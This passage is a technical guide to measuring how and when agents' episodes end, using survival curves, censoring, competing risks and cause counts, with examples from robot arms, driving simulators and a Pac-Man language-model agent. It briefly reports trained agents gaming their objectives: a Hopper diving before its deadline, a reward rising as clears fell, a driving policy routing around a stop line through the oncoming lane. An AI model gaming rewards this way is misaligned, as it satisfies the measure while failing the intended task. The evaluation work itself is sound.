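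Research on language-model agents has the same problem. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a constant hazard might explain why agents fail more often on tasks that would take a person longer. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates across tasks of different lengths can't establish this, because curves like the ones those analyses fitted can also come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant or rising hazard.

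Zhao's remedy is to run the same task more than once. Suppose agents succeed in half of all attempts at tasks of a certain length. If the tasks are equally hard, two attempts at the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If agents always succeed at half the tasks and always fail at the rest, both attempts will succeed 50% of the time. Repeated runs therefore show how much the tasks differ in difficulty, but estimating the hazard within a task from them requires further assumptions.

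A reinforcement-learning researcher has an easier job than Zhao because the simulator records the step on which each episode ends. The researcher can estimate a separate hazard for each starting state and layout by running each combination several times, with some randomness in the environment or the policy. In the relay experiments, this could show whether most failures came from a minority of the starting states.

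A survival curve from 500-step episodes, cut at step 50, can be treated as the result of a 50-step test only if the agent behaves the same way over the first 50 steps of both. Zhao tested a similar assumption in four experiments on two language models and found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that the two versions shared. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt, so it may not apply to a robot. But the assumption also fails for the Hopper agent that learned to dive just before a 300-step deadline, since its hazard depends on when it expects the episode to end.

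### Episodes cut off before they end

If every episode has the same cap, the estimate of S(t) is the number of episodes still running after t steps divided by the number that started. Estimating S(t) is harder when outside events stop episodes at different times. For example, the step limits in *V-ICAL Bench* range from 16 to 150, real robots run out of battery, and computing jobs crash.

Statisticians call an episode censored when observation stops before the event of interest. If a robot was still walking when its battery ran out at step 30, the episode still shows that its fall would have come after step 30. Treating step 30 as the time of the fall discards that information and systematically underestimates survival (*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring*, 2026).

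The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses each episode for as long as it was under observation. Suppose researchers test a walking robot in eight episodes with a limit of 100 steps. The robot falls at steps 20, 40 and 70. Battery changes interrupt two episodes at steps 30 and 50, and three episodes reach the limit. For each fall, the estimator calculates the share of episodes still under observation that continued past that step. It then multiplies these shares.

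| Step | Episodes under observation | Falls | Share that got past | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 40 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.729 |
| 70 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.547 |

The general formula is

S(t) = product of (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ) over all steps j up to t

where dⱼ is the number of falls at step j and nⱼ is the number of episodes under observation just before it. The estimated chance of lasting 100 steps is therefore 54.7%. Counting the battery changes as falls would give 3/8, or 37.5%, and leaving out the two interrupted episodes would give 3/6, or 50%. Leaving them out wastes the evidence that the robot walked safely for 30 and 50 steps.

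The estimator assumes that censored episodes would have gone on to fail at the same rate as the episodes still under observation. That is reasonable when episodes are cut off by a battery that runs down on a schedule. The assumption fails if an operator stops the robot whenever it starts to wobble, because the interrupted episodes are then the ones most likely to end in a fall, and the estimated survival curve is too high.

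Out-of-bounds endings often have this problem, because an agent that is losing control is more likely to cross a boundary. The episodes that end this way may therefore be worse than the ones that stay inside. Even when the software records an out-of-bounds ending as a truncation, an analyst should censor the episode only if there is reason to think the agent would otherwise have carried on as well as in the other episodes.

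Once there is a survival curve, the area under it up to a chosen time τ gives the restricted mean survival time. This is the mean capped length again, but now corrected for episodes that stopped early. In the example, the curve is at 1 for 20 steps, 0.875 for 20, 0.729 for 30 and 0.547 for 30, so the restricted mean is

20 × 1 + 20 × 0.875 + 30 × 0.729 + 30 × 0.547 = 75.8 steps

Treating the battery changes as falls would give 63.8. The average has to be restricted to the first 100 steps because the estimated probability of still standing at step 100 is over one half. The full average depends on what happens after that, and *An application of restricted mean survival time in a competing risks setting* notes that estimating it would require extrapolating beyond the last observation.

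The choice of τ can change which agent has the higher average. Suppose agent A fails at step 10 in 20% of episodes, agent B fails at step 100 in half of its episodes, and neither fails at any other time. Up to step 100, A averages 82 steps and B averages 100. Up to step 500, A averages 402 and B averages 300. *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* makes the general point that the difference between two restricted means can change sign if the survival curves cross.

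The cap on episode length also affects the average time to reach a goal when failed episodes are counted as lasting the full time limit. *OSCAR* (2026), a study of robots that find their way around temporary obstacles, assigns every failed episode its time limit of 3,600 seconds, and attributes one method's poor average to this large value. If a robot reaches its goal in 100 seconds in 95% of episodes and gets stuck in the rest, its average is 275 seconds with a limit of 3,600 seconds and 125 seconds with a limit of 600, even though it behaves the same way in both cases. Counting failures at the full limit is fine if the report states the limit alongside the average and uses the same limit for every agent.

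### When success removes episodes from the count

Success often ends an episode too, and an agent that has reached the goal can no longer crash. Treating successes as censored can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the chance of a crash.

Suppose a robot runs 100 episodes. It reaches the goal at step 50 in 60 of them, crashes at step 80 in 20, and is still going at the 100-step limit in the other 20. The robot crashes in 20% of episodes. If the successes count as censored, only 40 episodes are still being observed at step 80 and half of them crash, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the crash probability is 50%.

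The right tool here is the cumulative incidence, which multiplies the hazard of a crash at each step by the chance that the episode is still running at all:

chance of a crash by step t = sum, over steps j up to t, of P(still running just before j) × hazard of a crash at j

In the example, 40% of episodes are still running at step 80 and half of those crash, which gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%.

*Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* (Ranstam, Kärrholm and colleagues, 2011) discusses the same issue for hip replacements, where a patient may die before the implant fails. In a Danish register of 84,843 operations, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of implant failure was 4.3% after five years and the cumulative incidence was 4.1%. After ten years, when more patients had died, the estimates were 8.5% and 7.2%. The gaps are small because most patients were still alive. In a reinforcement-learning test, most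 episodes may end in success within seconds, so the error can be far larger.

The higher figure, 50%, can still serve as an estimate of how often the robot would crash if reaching the goal didn't end the episode. Ranstam and colleagues argue that patients deciding on surgery may reasonably want a similar estimate, of how likely the implant is to fail if they live long enough. The 50% is correct only if the 60 successful runs would have gone on to crash as often as the others, which is doubtful because the quick successes may have come from easier layouts or steadier driving. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* points out that such an assumption can't be tested from the data, because nobody observes what would have happened after the first ending.

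Rival endings also complicate comparisons between training and test settings. If an agent has a 0.2% chance of crashing on every step and needs 50 steps to reach the goal in training, it crashes in 9.5% of episodes. If the goal is further away in the test and takes 200 steps to reach, it crashes in 33%. The crash rate more than triples, even though the agent is no more likely to crash on any given step. Comparing crash hazards avoids this problem, because the hazard is 0.2% per step in both settings.

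### Timing a robot arm

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) is the most thorough use of these methods on physical robots. In this benchmark, a robot arm moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Four models (GR00T, OpenPI, ACT and SmolVLA) controlled the arm after learning from the same 449 human demonstrations. They learned by imitation instead of reinforcement learning, but their episodes should be measured the same way.

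Each episode involves several objects, and the quantity of interest is the time T from one successful placement to the next. Arkhangelskiy handles the different endings as follows:

- A successful placement gives an observed value of T.
- If time runs out, the unfinished attempt is censored, because the robot was still working when the test stopped.
- If the robot loses an item outside the workspace, or triggers a safety stop, T is infinite, because the robot can't recover.

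Setting T to infinity for a lost item avoids the error described above. Censoring lost items would treat them as items the robot could still have placed. With an infinite T, they stay in the calculation as items the robot never places, so the curve of completed placements levels off below 100%.

Between 64% and 89% of episodes ran out of time, depending on the model, so counting every timeout as a permanent failure would have made all four models appear to fail permanently in most episodes. ACT and SmolVLA also failed in different ways, with ACT losing the most items and SmolVLA triggering by far the most safety stops.

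Arkhangelskiy then summarised the same curves in several ways. SmolVLA was clearly the worst model, but the order of the other three depended on the summary.

| Summary | GR00T | OpenPI | ACT | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted mean time per placement, up to 240 seconds | 77.2 s | 77.7 s | 100.9 s | GR00T |
| Speed relative to a human operator, averaged over the four objects | 13.3% | 13.8% | 10.5% | OpenPI |
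| Share of placements completed within 30 seconds | 51% | 47% | 44% | GR00T |
| Chance of beating the human operator's time | 9.5% | 10.0% | 13.4% | ACT |

None of the statistical tests separated GR00T from OpenPI. ACT's rise from third place to first is more informative. Its curve crosses the other two because it completes more placements very quickly but takes longer over the rest. A person operating the same robot by remote control averaged 10.5 seconds, so only a model's fastest placements have any chance of beating the person's time. When Arkhangelskiy compared the models with one another, ACT had no advantage: it was faster than OpenPI in 51% of comparisons and faster than GR00T in 50%.

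The cap of 240 seconds affects the restricted mean too, because each lost item counts as 240 seconds. OpenPI lost 4.2% of its items, which adds about 10 seconds to its average of 77.7. Raising the cap can also make the same robot look worse on one measure and better on another. Arkhangelskiy varied the cap from 30 to 240 seconds and found that a higher cap lowered the number of items placed per hour but raised the average time between failures, because each lost item counted as more time.

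Arkhangelskiy calculated margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole episodes with replacement and recomputing each summary. Resampling individual placements would have made the margins too narrow, because placements in the same episode share a starting arrangement and their times have a correlation of about 0.7. Given this correlation, Arkhangelskiy estimates that 35 episodes with about 154 placements provide as much information for comparing two models as 68 independent placements.

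The same correlation creates a problem that resampling can't fix. All the items in an episode share one time budget, so several slow placements leave less time for the next. The time limit then cuts that attempt off early, and because slow placements cluster, it would probably have been slow too. This violates the Kaplan–Meier assumption that censored attempts are no different from the others, and probably makes slow models look somewhat faster than they are.

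In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy also varied the positions of the external camera and the destination bin. With both on the same side, GR00T completed 57.8% of its placements and OpenPI 51.1%. With them on opposite sides, the other bin partly blocked the camera's view, and GR00T fell to 35.6% while OpenPI fell only to 45.0%. A curve that pools both arrangements hides this reversal, and which model ranks higher on it depends on how many episodes used each arrangement.

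### Longer episodes after training

Training can change how long an agent's episodes last, and a time limit then affects the trained and untrained agents differently. *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this from a benchmark in which AI agents build AI systems. In one task, the agents use reinforcement learning to train a language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to do coding jobs by typing commands.

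The trained versions took longer on their tasks. The version trained by Claude Opus 5 averaged 29.6 turns per episode, compared with 19.4 before training. In the run by Claude Opus 5.5, the share of episodes longer than 60 turns rose from 2.7% to 12.6%. On a set of 73 test tasks, each with a 600-second limit, the untrained model never ran out of time, while most of the trained versions ran out between 4 and 22 times.

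The version trained by Opus 5 solved 50 of the 73 tasks, more than any other version, while the untrained model solved 32. Timeouts alone would suggest that training had made the model worse, because the trained version timed out 17 times, whereas all 41 of the untrained model's failures came in episodes that finished within the limit. The untrained model's short episodes often meant that it had stopped without solving the task.

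In another run, more output accompanied worse results. A version trained by the model MiniMax M3 often failed to finish its reasoning. In 74 of 100 software-repair tasks, it hit the per-turn text limit at least once without issuing a command, compared with 24 for the untrained model. It solved 9 tasks, while the untrained model solved 33.

Whether an episode reaches the 600-second limit also depends on the speed of the server. A policy that needs 30 turns may finish on a fast server and time out on a slow one, so the number of turns is better for comparing episodes run on different hardware. Finding out whether any of the 17 timed-out episodes would have succeeded with more time would require running those tasks again with a longer limit.

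## Counting why episodes end

Two agents can do equally badly in a test for different reasons. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two neural networks to drive on a map of Tartu, Estonia, using self-play, in which copies of the same policy control all the cars. They then tested both networks on unfamiliar roads in the driving simulator CARLA. The driving scores, which combine how much of each route the car completes with a penalty for infractions, were almost identical.

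| | Deep Sets network | Transformer network |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 30 | 29 |
| Route completed | 56% | 84% |
| Off-road driving | 3.28 | 0.72 |
| Red-light violations | 1.18 | 2.20 |
| Getting stuck | 0.60 | 0.14 |

The study gives no unit for the last three rows, but they still show that the Deep Sets network often left the road or got stuck, while the Transformer stayed on the road much better but ran more red lights. Improving the two networks would therefore require fixing different problems, which the scores don't reveal.

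In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) use a driving score that drops to zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area or misses its goal. Because a zero could mean any of these, they also report the three causes separately. An evaluator can do the same for any agent by recording why each episode ended.

### Recording the cause

The labels "termination" and "truncation" are too coarse for this purpose, since reaching a goal and crashing are both terminations. But many simulators already check for each cause separately. URBAN-SIM's *Termination Conditions* describes the checks for a wheeled robot in a simulated city. The episode ends when the robot runs out of time, hits something or reaches its destination, and a user can also have it end when the robot leaves a permitted region. The software passes these endings to the training logs. The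 evaluator should also save the step on which the episode ended, the starting state and the layout.

A check that ends episodes correctly in training may give wrong results in a test. Isaac Lab, a library for training simulated robots, includes a function that ends an episode when the robot's body drops below a minimum height (*Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.terminations*). The developers warn that it supports only flat ground, because it measures height from a fixed level instead of from the ground under the robot. On a test course with a deep enough dip, a robot that walked to the bottom without falling would still be counted as having fallen.

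Two causes can also occur on the same step, for example when a robot tumbles off the edge of a platform. The evaluator can rank the causes in advance or put such episodes in a category of their own. Either works if the rule is the same in the training and test settings.

### Shares, rates and hazards

The simplest measure is the share of episodes that end for each reason. Suppose a walking robot runs 100 episodes in its training setting and 100 in a test setting, with a limit of 500 steps per episode.

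| | Training setting | Test setting |
|---|---|---|
| Out of bounds | 10 | 10 |
| Falls | 20 | 80 |
| Time limit | 70 | 10 |
| Total steps | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Out-of-bounds endings per 1,000 steps | 0.25 | 1 |
| Falls per 1,000 steps | 0.5 | 8 |

Per 1,000 steps, the robot leaves the area four times as often in the test as in training. The share of episodes that end out of bounds doesn't show this difference. It is 10% in both settings, because in the test the robot usually falls before it has had much time to stray.

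The share is still the right figure for someone who wants to know how an episode will probably end.

Neither the share nor the rate shows when the endings happen. For that, an analyst can calculate a separate hazard for each cause k, known as the cause-specific hazard:

hₖ(t) = (episodes that end from cause k at step t) / (episodes still running just before step t)

The hazards for all the causes add up to the overall hazard at that step. Few episodes end on any one step, so it helps to group the steps into blocks of, say, 50. If all ten of the robot's out-of-bounds endings in the test came in the first block, the starting position would be a likely cause.

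### How causes compete

An episode can end only once, so a change that prevents one kind of ending leaves more time for the others. If every hazard is constant, the share of episodes that end from cause k within a limit of τ steps is

share = (hₖ / h) × (1 − (1 − h)^τ)

where h is the sum of the hazards. Suppose the robot has a 0.2% chance of falling on each step. Its chance of crossing the boundary is 0.6% per step in a narrow area and 0.1% in a wide one. With a limit of 500 steps, its episodes end as follows.

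| Boundary | Out of bounds | Falls | Time limit | Falls per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 74% | 25% | 2% | 2 |
| Wide | 26% | 52% | 22% | 2 |
| None | – | 63% | 37% | 2 |

Widening the area cuts out-of-bounds endings by about two-thirds. The share of episodes that end in a fall doubles, even though the robot is no more likely to fall on any given step. Someone who looked at only one of these figures would think the robot had improved or got worse, depending on the figure.

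Widening the area may also increase falls per 1,000 steps. That would suggest that the agent was already falling in many of the episodes that had ended out of bounds.

### Off-road endings on unfamiliar roads

Driving simulators are good for counting out-of-bounds endings because every map has a road edge. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021), an early study of unfamiliar roads, found that agents generalised better after training on a larger and more varied set of roads.

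In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) measured how often cars left the road. They trained a policy by self-play on 10,000 traffic scenes that the self-driving company Waymo had recorded. Each car had nine seconds to reach a goal position without hitting another car or touching the road edge. The table gives the average percentage of cars per scene.

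| Scenes | Reached the goal | Collided | Went off-road | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 training scenes | 99.84% | 0.38% | 0.26% | 0.13% |
| 10,000 unseen scenes | 99.81% | 0.44% | 0.31% | 0.14% |
| 13 selected scenes, original goals | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same 13 scenes, goals behind the cars | 53.5% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 41.7% |

Rows can add up to more than 100% because a car that collides or leaves the road stays in the episode and may still reach its goal. The table therefore counts events, and only the last column gives a single kind of ending, a timeout with no other mishap.

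The policy left the road about as often on unseen scenes as on training scenes. The difference of 0.05 percentage points has a standard error of about 0.03, so it could easily be due to chance.

The off-road rates look low partly because the episodes are short and many cars start next to their goals. Without those cars, the off-road rate was 0.6%, or about one event per 25 minutes of driving if every car stayed for the whole episode. The true rate per minute is higher because cars leave the scene when they reach their goals.

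Reporting distance avoids this dependence on episode length. *Pictura* (2026) gives the kilometres driven per infraction. Gigaflow, whose approach Sisask and colleagues followed, reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or off-road incidents, although its policy also controlled the other cars.

Placing the goals behind the cars greatly changed the results. Fewer than 2% of cars in the training data had made a U-turn or driven in reverse. Most of the cars that missed their new goals ran out of time without colliding or leaving the road. The time limit was long enough, because the cars reached the goals in all 13 scenes after 15 more minutes of training on those scenes. With so few scenes, the rise in off-road driving from 0% to 6.7% could be due to chance, but the rise in timeouts is too large for that.

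Leaving the road can become the most common failure when the roads change. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate drivers in one city and tested it in another. They then let it practise by self-play on a map of the new city. Traffic keeps right in Boston and left in Singapore. The table gives each kind of failure as a percentage of all episodes.

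| Move | Practice in the new city? | Off-road, with or without a collision | Collision only | Timeout only | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore | No | 36.0% | 1.2% | 20.5% | 57.7% |
| Boston to Singapore | Yes | 0.9% | 0.4% | 6.5% | 7.7% |
| Singapore to Boston | No | 26.9% | 3.1% | 33.3% | 63.3% |
| Singapore to Boston | Yes | 2.4% | 1.5% | 9.7% | 13.6% |

These percentages would give a different impression if they were shares of failures. In Singapore, timeouts rose from 36% of failures to 84% after practice, even though they happened only a third as often, because off-road failures fell even more sharply.

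The policies that were not trained in the new city used imitation learning, so their results may not apply to reinforcement learning. Episodes also count as failures only if the car doesn't reach its goal, so a car that cut across a verge and still arrived counts as a success.

A driving policy can cause more collisions when the other drivers change. Distelzweig and colleagues found that a policy trained by self-play almost never caused a collision when copies of itself drove the other cars. When the other cars followed a standard rule-based traffic model, it caused about ten times as many collisions, and that number did not fall steadily even over 100 billion training steps.

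The most common failure often matched the part of the setting that changed. New goals led to timeouts, new traffic to collisions, and new roads to off-road driving. This pattern is only suggestive, because the studies used different policies and simulators. It also doesn't always hold, since the move from Singapore to Boston produced more timeouts than off-road failures.

### What leaving the road can and can't reveal

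A car that never moves and a car that drives into a ditch may both earn a low return. If an episode ends because the car went out of bounds, the evaluator knows that the car moved, and when and where to look for the mistake. The evaluator can then check whether these endings cluster, for example at roundabouts or soon after the start.

Recording that an episode ended off-road doesn't show why the agent left the road. Sisask and colleagues examined 56 failures by hand in Waymax, another driving simulator. In 18% of them, the car drove too close to the road edge and hit it. In another 14%, the car was close to the edge and turned away so sharply that its rear end hit it. Both count as off-road, but the agent needed to steer away sooner in the first case and less sharply in the second.

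An agent may also leave the road because the reward gives it little reason to stay. During training, Sisask and colleagues gave each car its own penalty for hitting the road edge and included that penalty in the policy's input. Cars with very low penalties left the road more often, but raising the penalty above about a quarter of its maximum made no further difference.

One way to investigate further is to start the agent near the boundary. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives an example with two versions of the same driving model. The version trained by self-play slowed down and steered back into its lane, while the version trained by imitation drifted off the road. A plausible reason is that cars often get close to the edge during self-play but rarely do in recordings of expert drivers. This single example doesn't show how often either version recovers.

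### Where the boundary lies

The position of the boundary affects both how many episodes end there and how large the difference between training and test appears. Suppose the farthest an agent strays to either side in an episode follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in training and 0.7 metres in the test.

| Distance to the boundary | Out of bounds in training | Out of bounds in the test | Ratio |
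|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 32% | 48% | 1.5 |
| 1 m | 4.6% | 15% | 3.4 |
| 2 m | 0.006% | 0.43% | 68 |

The agent drives the same way in every row, yet an evaluator could truthfully report either that out-of-bounds endings rose by half or that they became 68 times as common.

Off-road counts at real road edges are just as sensitive to small shifts in a car's position. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) count a car as off-road if the rectangle around it crosses a road-edge line on the map. When they replayed recordings of human drivers, 0.8% of the drives counted as off-road. Rounding the recorded movements to the steps the simulator allows shifted the cars by an average of about 10 centimetres, and the rate rose to 1.2%.

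A driving policy trained purely by self-play went off-road in 0.6% of unseen scenes in which the other cars followed recorded human routes. The human drivers had a higher off-road rate, so at this level the count may reflect how precisely the map marks the road edge more than how safely the policy drives. Training the policy to stay close to human driving, using 30 minutes of recordings, raised its off-road rate to 1.4% but cut the rate of collisions it caused from 2.1% to 0.7%. It may have copied people's habit of driving near the edge or moved over to avoid other cars, but the counts don't show which.

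A mismatch between training and test rules can also create failures. Sisask and colleagues watched 110 of their Transformer's red-light violations in CARLA. In about 84% of them, the light turned red after the car had already crossed the stop line. Their training simulator penalises a car only for touching the line while the light is red, whereas CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but isn't fully inside the junction. The remaining 16% were real faults that the training rule had encouraged. The stop line covered only the car's own lane, so the policy drove around it through the oncoming lane.

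To compare training and test, the evaluator should therefore start with the boundary used in training and the same definition of crossing it. Otherwise the two counts refer to different events. Using the same boundary matters even more if the agent can see it, because moving it could also change how the agent behaves.

Varying the boundary shows how much the result depends on its arbitrary placement, and may not require new episodes. If the agent can't see the boundary, an analyst can run the test once with a wide boundary and save the agent's path in each episode. The analyst can then work out when each episode would have ended with any narrower boundary, and recount the causes.

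A third option is to let episodes continue past the boundary and see whether the agent recovers, falls or wanders until time runs out. Lan and colleagues did this in the relay experiments and found that the simulator's height rule had somewhat exaggerated the failure rate. But if training episodes always ended at the boundary, the agent has had no practice beyond it, so its performance there should be reported separately from the main result.

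When several agents share a scene, the way the simulator handles one agent's collision can affect the others. GPUDrive, the simulator in the 2025 study by Cornelisse and colleagues, can ignore the collision, stop the car or remove the car from the scene. A stopped car becomes an obstacle the others have to drive around, while removing it leaves them more room. The same policy may therefore have different collision counts under these two rules.

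### A Pac-Man agent that won all its practice games

In *Where It Breaks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B to play Pac-Man from a text description of the maze. On each move, the model chooses one of the open directions. It clears the maze by eating all the ordinary pellets, and fails if it loses all four lives to the ghosts or reaches a limit of 512 moves. Training had seven stages, from a 7-by-7 maze with one ghost and 9 pellets to a 15-by-15 maze with four ghosts and 118 pellets.

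The researchers had good reason to count clears and not just reward. In an earlier version that played from screenshots, they added rewards for partial progress. In one run, the average reward rose from 49 to 126, while the number of clears fell from 15 to 2 out of 96.

In the final stage, most training games started from saved positions shortly before the agent had lost a life. In one batch of 192 training games, the agent won every time, but few of these were full games:

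- 132 games started from saved positions in the final stage. In 96 of them, at most 15 of the 118 pellets were left, and in 48 of those there was only one.
- 36 games started from saved positions in the second stage, which is much easier.
- 24 were full games in the final stage.

The 132 restarts used only 11 different positions, from two mazes and three earlier games. After winning all 24 full games, the agent won only 16 of 36 in the next batch, although it won 114 of that batch's 120 final-stage restarts. On eight mazes held out for testing, a version from slightly earlier in training cleared 54 of 96 full games, or 56%.

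Part of the difference comes from game length. The restarts averaged 117 moves, and the full games averaged 363. If every move carried the same risk of losing, an agent that won 56% of 363-move games would win about 83% of 117-move games.

Over 50 earlier training updates, though, the agent won final-stage restarts about as often as full games (65% and 63%). The saved positions came from just before a death, so they may have been dangerous enough to offset the advantage of a shorter game. A win rate from mixed starting positions is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the mix and how much of the task remained.

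The researchers then tested two checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) on an eighth stage that the agent had not trained on. Its mazes were larger and had a different structure, and the number of pellets rose from 118 to 192.

| | Checkpoint 270 | Checkpoint 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 7: full games cleared | 77 of 96 | 61 of 96 |
| Stage 8: full games cleared | 0 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
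| Stage 8: game over | 92 | 84 |
| Stage 8: time limit | 4 | 12 |
| Stage 8: total decisions | 25,066 | 28,994 |
| Stage 8: mean decisions per game | 261 | 302 |
| Stage 8: game-overs per 1,000 decisions | 3.7 | 2.9 |

The clear rate is zero for both checkpoints. Ghosts stopped the agent far more often than the time limit did. The later checkpoint survived longer on average. If every timeout used all 512 moves, about half of the increase came from the eight additional timeouts and half from games in which the agent took longer to lose its last life. The rate of game-overs fell by about a fifth, although chance could explain a difference of that size.

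Time might have become the main obstacle if the agent had avoided the ghosts. The 24 full games in the winning batch took an average of 363 moves to clear 118 pellets, or about 3.1 moves per pellet. At that pace, 192 pellets would take 590 moves, well over the 512-move limit. Only the fastest of those games had a quick enough pace. The pace may differ in larger mazes, but the calculation suggests that better survival alone could have turned many of the game-overs into timeouts.

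Raising only the move limit could have changed the result of at most 4 games for the first checkpoint and 12 for the second, because the other games ended before reaching the limit.

### How much zero out of 96 can prove

An agent that clears none of 96 games may still have a small chance of clearing one. If that chance is p and the games are independent, the probability of seeing no clears is (1 − p)⁹⁶. The upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval is the value of p that makes this probability 2.5%:

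p = 1 − 0.025^(1/96) = 3.8%

A one-sided 95% bound uses 5% instead of 2.5% and gives 3.1%. The common shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same answer.

But the 96 games covered only eight mazes, with 12 attempts at each. The 3.8% is a reasonable upper bound on the average success rate in those eight mazes, but it is too low for new mazes of the same kind, because if the agent fails a maze once, it will probably fail it again. In the extreme case, all 12 attempts at a maze would have the same result, leaving only eight independent observations and an upper bound of 1 − 0.025^(1/8), or 37%.

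The truth probably lies somewhere in between. If two attempts at the same maze have a correlation of 0.2, the 96 games are worth about

96 / (1 + 11 × 0.2) = 30

independent ones, and the upper bound is about 12%.

The same problem affects the 77 clears out of 96 in stage 7. Treating the games as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 87%, which is too narrow as an estimate for new mazes. The researchers also used these mazes to choose between checkpoints, which tends to favour checkpoints that scored well by luck, and they couldn't fully verify that no test maze had appeared in training.

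The results also varied greatly during training. Checkpoint 305, between the two in the table, cleared only 27 of 96 games in the same stage-7 mazes. Playing more games with one checkpoint would measure that checkpoint more precisely, but measuring how much the training method's results vary requires repeating the training with different random seeds. For a single checkpoint, playing 96 different mazes once each, instead of eight mazes 12 times each, would justify the 3.8% bound for new mazes with the same number of games.

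## Telling poor generalisation from poor training

The Pac-Man model may have scored zero out of 96 in the larger mazes because it learned habits that only work in smaller ones. Or the larger mazes may be too hard for the training method, in which case a model trained in them from the start would have failed too. Telling which explanation is right requires training a second model in the larger mazes and comparing the two. Counting how the first model's games ended isn't enough, because the ghosts might catch it in either case.

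### Splitting the shortfall

The second agent, the specialist, trains directly in the test setting with the same algorithm and the same number of steps. Its score splits the first agent's shortfall into two parts:

best possible − score = (best possible − specialist) + (specialist − score)

The equation always holds because the specialist's score cancels out. The first bracket measures the training method's shortfall that remains even when an agent practises in the test setting. The second measures how much the agent loses by practising elsewhere.

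Suppose two agents both score 60 out of a possible 500 in a test.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | 480 | 150 |
| Test score | 60 | 60 |
| Specialist's test score | 470 | 90 |
| Shortfall from poor training (500 − specialist) | 30 | 410 |
| Shortfall from poor generalisation (specialist − score) | 410 | 30 |

Agent A learned its training setting almost perfectly but kept little of that skill in the test. More varied training settings would probably help it. Neither Agent B nor its specialist learned well, so Agent B needs a better algorithm, more practice or a more informative reward.

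The training score alone would have led to the same diagnoses here, but it can mislead when the test is harder than training. If Agent A's specialist had scored 90 instead of 470, the split would be 410 + 30 despite the training score of 480. Another way to deal with this problem is to make the test easier, as Blüml and colleagues did with Atari games.

This split applies to two of the earlier experiments. In Amidar, the specialist did far better than the original agent on boards with filled-in segments, so most of the loss came from poor generalisation. In Breakout through a camera, even the specialist scored poorly, so training elsewhere explains only about 0.47 points of the 11.6-point drop. The rest comes from how little the algorithm could learn through the camera.

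### What a specialist can stand in for

*Contextualize Me* (2022) defines the "optimality gap" as the difference between the best possible return and the agent's return, averaged over the test contexts. The best possible return is often unknown, in which case *Contextualize Me* substitutes the return of a specialist agent trained on each context. It notes that this estimate is uncertain, because the specialist may fall short of the best possible return and the result depends on how much the specialist was trained.

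The paper's CartPole experiment compared one general agent, trained on 64 pole lengths without being told the length, with 64 specialists, each trained on one of those lengths. The general agent scored at least 30 points lower on average and completed around 40% fewer episodes. Every agent faced only lengths it had trained on, so unfamiliar lengths can't explain the difference. The general agent had a harder task because it needed one policy that worked for every length.

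A specialist used as a benchmark can also do worse than the agent being tested. In *Kinetix* (2024), a collection of two-dimensional physics puzzles, one level requires a car to jump a gap. The car first has to back away from the goal to gain speed, which lowers its reward. A specialist trained on this level for 1 billion steps never reached the goal. A general agent, trained for 5 billion steps on randomly generated levels, solved it about 5% of the time without having seen it before.

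The second bracket is then negative, which would be strange for a measure of generalisation. It shows that the specialist got stuck on a solvable level. This happened on only 2 of the 74 hand-designed levels, but it means that a specialist's near-zero score doesn't prove that a test is impossible.

### A floor under the score

The score of random play in the same settings, called the random floor, gives a lower reference point. Suppose random play scores 20 in the invented example. The share of the learnable skill that each agent shows in the test is then

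(score − floor) / (specialist − floor)

This is 40/450, or 9%, for Agent A and 40/70, or 57%, for Agent B. If the floor were 60 instead, neither agent would have shown any skill in the test.

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured the floor, the score from random play, for eight Procgen games. For each game, he trained six PPO agents on 200 levels, three with each of two network designs, for 8 million steps each. Every agent then played 384 episodes on the training levels and 384 on 100 other levels. He evaluated random play in the same way on the same selections of levels, so the floor and the agents' scores are directly comparable.

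PPO produces a probability for each action. Keshari also evaluated each agent both by sampling actions from these probabilities and by always taking the most probable action. The table gives the average return.

| Game | Training levels, sampled actions | New levels, sampled actions | New levels, most probable action | New levels, random floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 18.12 | 18.35 | 17.89 | 1.67 |
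| FruitBot | 24.10 | 22.89 | 25.79 | −2.66 |
| BigFish | 4.40 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 0.84 |
| CoinRun | 5.74 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 3.28 |
| Miner | 7.48 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Dodgeball | 1.69 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| BossFight | 1.70 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.09 |
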